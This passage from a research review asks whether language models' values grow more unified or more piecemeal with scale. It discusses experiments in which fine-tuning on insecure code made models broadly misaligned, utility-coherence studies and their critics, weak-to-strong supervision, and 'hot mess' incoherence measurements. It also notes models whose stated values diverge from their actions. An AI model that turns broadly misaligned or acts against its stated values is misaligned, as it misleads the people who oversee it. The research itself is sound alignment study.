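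Schreiber and Goldstein tested the effect of model size directly by fine-tuning GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. The open models came from four families, the largest had 671 billion parameters, and all were trained with the same rank-32 LoRA. Each model was scored against a copy trained on secure code. Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. Among the open models, misalignment was consistent across both seeds only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. At a fixed rank, a LoRA has more parameters in a larger model, so the most affected models generally had the most adjustable parameters for learning the narrow skill.

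Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and broad misalignment across 13 training sets. The most affected of their eight models had 14 billion parameters, and the 8-billion version of Qwen3 was slightly more affected than the 32-billion version. But their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so their results don't conflict with a rise in misalignment above 200 billion. Drake and Eberstadt mention work on the Gemma family in which larger models were less susceptible. Neither set of results suggests that broad misalignment disappears as models get larger.

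The order of events in training also counts against the idea that models need the persona to learn the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training. On average, a model had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding task before its misalignment became statistically detectable. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that point at step 8 of 40. If an update with few adjustable parameters relied on the persona because it couldn't learn the task otherwise, the misalignment should have appeared along with the skill. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its step size to 3 percent of the default, which kept 98 percent of the task performance and removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

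The delay looks more like grokking, in which training also replaces a solution that already works. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Anna Soligo and colleagues that describes broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss. On that view, simplicity bias could produce broad misalignment in a model with ample capacity. The evidence on timing is incomplete, since a test for statistical significance could miss a small early rise in misalignment. In two runs, the models also became less truthful before they had learned much of the task, which suggests that the general habit may have come first.

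### What this implies about values

Among the experiments on limited capacity, the rank studies come closest to testing the argument on dispositions. They support one step of it, that restricting what training can change may favour a broad disposition over a narrow habit. However, these studies restrict the rank of an update, which has little to do with the model's total number of parameters. A model with a great deal of unused capacity can still be fine-tuned at rank 1.

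Adding parameters doesn't remove a restriction of this kind. If developers keep the rank at 32 while their models grow wider, the update covers a smaller fraction of the possible directions in each matrix, even though it contains more parameters. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 LoRA could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which gives developers a reason to keep ranks low. The limit would then come from a training decision, and developers could lift it by using more computing power.

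The experiments also differ from value systematization, in which separate values merge into a simpler one. Fine-tuning strengthened a disposition the models already had, and the researchers did not test whether the models' other values had merged with it. Wang and colleagues needed only a few hundred harmless examples to restore GPT-4o's alignment, which suggests that its earlier dispositions were still largely in place. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of good behaviour might similarly strengthen a broad good character, but the insecure-code experiments provide little evidence of how often this would work.

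It is unclear how far the rank results extend beyond Qwen2.5. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B, a Google model of similar size, and it wrote insecure code 21 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for its control. But its rate of broad misalignment was only 1.7 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the control, a difference that could be due to chance.

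## Values compared across language models of different sizes

The fine-tuning experiments limited what training could change in a model of fixed size, so they don't show what happens to values as models grow. The argument from limited capacity allows two opposite predictions. If extra parameters relieve the pressure to compress, larger models should hold more piecemeal values, with more special cases. If a widening range of tasks strengthens that pressure, or if greater intelligence brings value systematization, larger models should hold fewer and broader values. Four lines of research compare related properties across models of different sizes, but none directly measures how compactly a model stores its values.

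### Fitting one scale to thousands of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested in *Utility Engineering* whether a model's choices were consistent with one another. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded the percentage of times the model chose each event.

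If the choices fit together, a single number for each outcome, its utility, should predict them. The researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicted each choice with

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. A program adjusts all the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the fit uses about 9,000 of them. The test is how often the fitted numbers predict the model's choice on pairs left out of the fitting.

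Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices and conclude that coherent value systems emerge with scale. The fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's choices correctly 92.0 percent of the time, against 50.3 percent for a program that answers at random. Across 18 open and 5 commercial models, the accuracy of the fit correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. They treated gambles more consistently too: the utility of a half chance of $100 was closer to the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing.

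### Coherence and compactness

Coherence means that choices don't contradict one another. Compactness means that a short description produces them, and the two can come apart.

Storing a separate choice for each of the 124,750 pairs would take 124,750 bits. A model whose choices never contradict each other needs only a ranking of the 500 outcomes, which takes log2(500!), or about 3,800 bits. Coherence is therefore a form of compression, but the ranking is still a list of 500 entries that may have nothing in common. A model could rank a kayak above a coffee mug and the mug above a carbon tax for no reason and still get a perfect score for coherence. A principle such as "choose whatever helps the most people" would take a few hundred bits, and it could also be used to rank outcomes that aren't on the list.

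A model with a short principle can also be incoherent. To apply that principle, it has to estimate how many people each outcome helps, and if the estimates change with the phrasing, its choices will form cycles.

The utility fit can't distinguish these cases, because it is also a table, with two numbers for every outcome. The fit also improves for a reason that has little to do with values. A network that scores each option separately and then compares the scores will produce no preference cycles, whatever the scores are. Smaller models may do worse only because they are worse at reading and comparing two options. MMLU also uses multiple-choice questions answered with a letter, so a model that handles this format badly would do badly on both measures.

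Models sometimes always chose "A" or always chose "B", whichever outcome it stood for, and this was more common in smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging over the two orders in which the options were presented turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and doing so improved the fit of their utility model a good deal. That supports their interpretation, though a model that failed to understand the question would give the same pattern.

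The closest the paper comes to measuring compactness is a probe, a simple formula that predicts an outcome's utility from the model's internal activations. The probe uses the same weights for every outcome, so if it predicts well, the utilities follow some shared pattern in how the model represents the world. The probe did little better than chance in Llama-3.2-1B, but almost as well as the fitted table in Llama-3.3-70B. This is mild evidence that larger models have a more unified scale. However, the probe also has more weights in a wider model, and a small model's noisy choices are harder to predict.

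### Changing the wording and the answer format

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question within software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

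Critics have concentrated on a more specific result. Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to work out how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for one in another, and got about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to each country,

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and looked for the numbers at which two curves give the same utility. If both countries have the same a and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). With a = 0.3, a difference of only 0.7 in utility becomes a rate of ten to one, so a small change in the answers can alter the rate dramatically.

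*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that how a model valued lives in different countries changed with the response scale. The model rated the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries on a four-point scale without one. Another critic reworded the original question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In an online discussion, Mazeika agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

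The strong correlations and the unstable exchange rates are compatible because the outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a kayak, and almost any two sensible rankings of them will correlate. Fine distinctions between similar outcomes can still change with the format, and a model would need either a principle or a special case to make them.

Other work finds the same instability. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking moral questions in several phrasings reveals contradictions that a single phrasing does not. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently*, compared the values that five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters expressed in short and long answers, and found that they correlated only weakly. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) is about how a model's deployment setting reshapes its preferences, and points out that Mazeika and colleagues treat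 leftover inconsistencies as random variation. If the variation depends on context instead, it looks more like the contextual influences of shard theory than like noise around a single scale.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models that estimate a person's preferences on their behalf. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The models' estimates violated conditions like this so much that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. Because the estimates are of other people's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about a model's own values.

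### Newer models on longer ladders

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure with seven recent models and four topics: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and 95.6 percent for the best model. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, reached 93.6 percent, about the same as the 93.4 percent for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The fit was good, but it hardly depended on size among these models. The paper's main finding is a gap between these choices and what the models do, which weakens the case for calling the fitted numbers values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models revealed through their actions rather than stated.

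Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test in *Incoherent Values*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and turned each into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about medicine, for example, might run from a drug that eases a symptom to one that cures the disease. They discarded ladders with an unclear order, which left 100, and asked models to choose between every rung and each of 30 unrelated statements. A model should pick a higher rung over a given statement at least as often as it picks a lower one. Each model's choices produced 3,000 seven-point curves, and its score is the percentage that never dip.

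| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | not tested |

Scores don't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and a model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points, more than the difference between most sizes, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

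When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the higher one about 97 percent of the time, so confusion about the ladders didn't cause the failures. The contradictions appeared only when the models compared rungs with an unrelated statement. Most of the curves also rose overall, despite local reversals, so the models did respond to the rungs.

The test counts even a tiny dip as a failure but passes a flat curve. A model that always picks the ladder statement, or never does, therefore gets a perfect score without responding to the rungs. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, which may account for part of its high score.

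Differences between topics are more informative about piecemeal values than the averages are. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68 percent on ladders about life and species and 38 percent on personal freedom. With reasoning, the gap widened to 89 against 39 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training text, where people disagree about freedom and religion. If so, the largest models they tested have not merged these conflicting attitudes into a principle, and extra reasoning mostly helps where the attitudes were already consistent.

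### A deep value against a surface feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which rule a model infers when two rules fit the same examples. The model reads a series of choices that a person made between AI tools. In every example, the person prefers a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally, so the person might care about avoiding harm or might just like formal writing. The model then predicts whether the person would choose a tool that avoids harm and writes informally or one that is fair and writes formally. The score is how often the model predicts the choice that matches the deep value, which in this example is avoiding harm.

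Each model answered 12,000 test questions built from 400 combinations of values, surface features and settings. The nine models scored 0.30 on average, and all of them scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Family | Smallest version | Middle version | Largest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) | 0.37 | – | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 (Nano, Mini, full) | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
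| GPT-4o (Mini, full) | 0.27 | – | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash-Lite, Flash) | 0.34 | – | 0.40 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared a smaller model with a larger one in five pairs, and in three of them the smaller model followed the deep value more often. The average gap was only 0.07, so size seems to have made little difference. If anything, the larger models followed the surface feature slightly more often.

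A model that treated each example as a separate case would have no basis for choosing in the test and should score near 0.5. A score of 0.30 therefore means that the models did learn a general rule, usually "this person likes formal writing". That rule and the intended one are both short, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether bigger models compress more. It does show that compressing a set of choices can yield a principle that nobody intended, as Hubinger and colleagues expected for objectives.

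The examples support both rules equally well, so following the surface feature isn't clearly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that predicting the deep value isn't always reasonable. But the models scored only 0.33 even when told to go by the value. They could match options to values accurately when told which values were involved. This suggests they had trouble inferring the value from the choices. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, because the reasoning tended to focus on surface features. In the ladder experiment, by contrast, reasoning made most models' choices more consistent.

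The examples were in the prompt, so the models' weights didn't change. A network needs no spare parameters to process 40 examples, so its capacity can't have limited what it learned from them. Scores were also nearly identical for the shortest and longest lists of examples. The benchmark measures how models learned to generalise in earlier training, and fine-tuning on the same choices might give a different result.

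### Students that copy fewer of their teacher's mistakes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in the computing power used for pretraining. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

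They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

If a supervisor scores 60 percent and a student model could reach 90 percent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 percent with the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

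On examples that the supervisor had got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did. This counts against the idea that extra capacity leads to piecemeal learning, which should have made larger students memorise more of the labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues call the result surprising, since the larger students had more capacity and trained to imitate the same labels. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. As with the Skywork reward models, the larger networks may already have represented the concepts behind the correct answers, but no pattern that fits the supervisor's mistakes.

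That is the best evidence in this group that bigger models tend to learn a general rule even when they could easily store a table of verdicts. The same paper also reports limits. Students copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, and agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points. In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap.

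Results were weakest on the task closest to values, predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent. Larger students therefore seem to fall back on a general rule when they already have a clear concept of the right answer, as with grammar or factual inference. Human preferences may be a less definite concept, or the models may have represented them less clearly.

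Later work examined when a student can surpass its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a student predicting a quantity beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also concludes that the student shouldn't train for too long, or it will overfit the weak labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the gains to the student correcting wrong labels and extending what it has learned to cases the labels covered poorly. Both mechanisms require training to stop before the student memorises everything. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data the student would imitate its teacher perfectly, so the amount of training matters along with the number of parameters.

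### Intelligence and the "hot mess"

If intelligence compresses goals, smarter agents should behave more as if they were pursuing a single goal. In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested whether people's impressions fit this prediction. He recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which he described as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour. The raters didn't know his hypothesis.

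In a survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, raters judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organisations or AI models. He calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence, but gives good reasons for caution. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. A clever animal's plans are also harder to follow, so a crow could seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether more intelligent entities are less coherent or only seem that way.

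Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, replaced opinions with measurements. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and includes variance if its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

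Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.24 from bias and 0.16 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.20, with 0.08 from bias and 0.12 from variance. Both parts of the error are smaller in the larger model, but its incoherence is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the small model.

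The comparison used Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and test questions were grouped by how long the largest model spent reasoning about them. Larger models were more accurate on every group. As size increased, errors became more consistent on the easiest questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Reasoning length affected consistency more than size did. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question, its errors were less consistent, even though its accuracy was about the same.

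Choosing between a kayak and a mug, as in the work of Mazeika and colleagues, takes one word, so it resembles the easy questions, on which larger models became more coherent. This helps to reconcile the two sets of results. Small variations can build up over long tasks with many steps, and an agent acting in the world can't always undo an early mistake. Averaging several attempts reduces variance, but only works where the agent can start again.

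Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Every training example came from one short procedure with one objective. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. A larger network can therefore have a simple aim and still behave erratically.

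They infer that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. That conclusion is broader than their evidence. Apart from a set of questions about AI safety, their tasks have correct answers and the errors are mostly failures of ability, so the results don't show whether a model's values are unified. They also note that their tasks had well-specified objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, larger models could learn it reliably, and bias would then account for most of their error.

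### What else changes with size

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. Mazeika and colleagues plotted coherence against MMLU scores, which depend on the quality and amount of training as well as the number of parameters. The models they compared include Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size, and the Llama 2 models, which were trained on far less text than the Llama 3.1 models. A trend across these models could therefore come from the extra text rather than from size.

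Post-training may matter even more. Ajayi and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 both as a finished assistant and as a base model with only pretraining. Both have the same number of parameters, but 79.5 percent of the assistant's curves never dipped, compared with 10.1 percent of the base model's. Some of this gap probably comes from the measurement. They read the base model's preferences from its probabilities, which vary smoothly, so even tiny dips counted as failures, while the assistant gave outright answers that were usually unanimous. Even so, the gap is much larger than any difference between sizes in their results.

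Developers also often train small commercial models on a larger model's outputs, a process called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation made GPT-5.4 Mini more coherent than GPT-5.4. The small model learns from examples that a larger network has already made more regular, so its preferences could become more coherent for reasons unrelated to its own capacity. If so, comparisons within a product line may be weak evidence of how parameter count affects coherence.

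*Utility Engineering* also reports that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data causes this. Random answers from small models would also produce this pattern, because noise lowers the correlation between any two sets of preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which different models stated almost identical values but often acted inconsistently with them. Agreement in stated values may therefore show that the models learned to talk about values in the same way.

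Among these studies, Burns and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of sizes, using models that shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset and had no post-training. But they varied pretraining compute, which depends on both a model's size and how long it trains. Larger models also start with better concepts, so the same fine-tuning data can teach them something different. For example, low-rank fine-tuning made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned but had little effect on smaller models in the same family. None of these experiments tried to give a small model the same concepts as a large one, which would help show what the extra parameters do by themselves.
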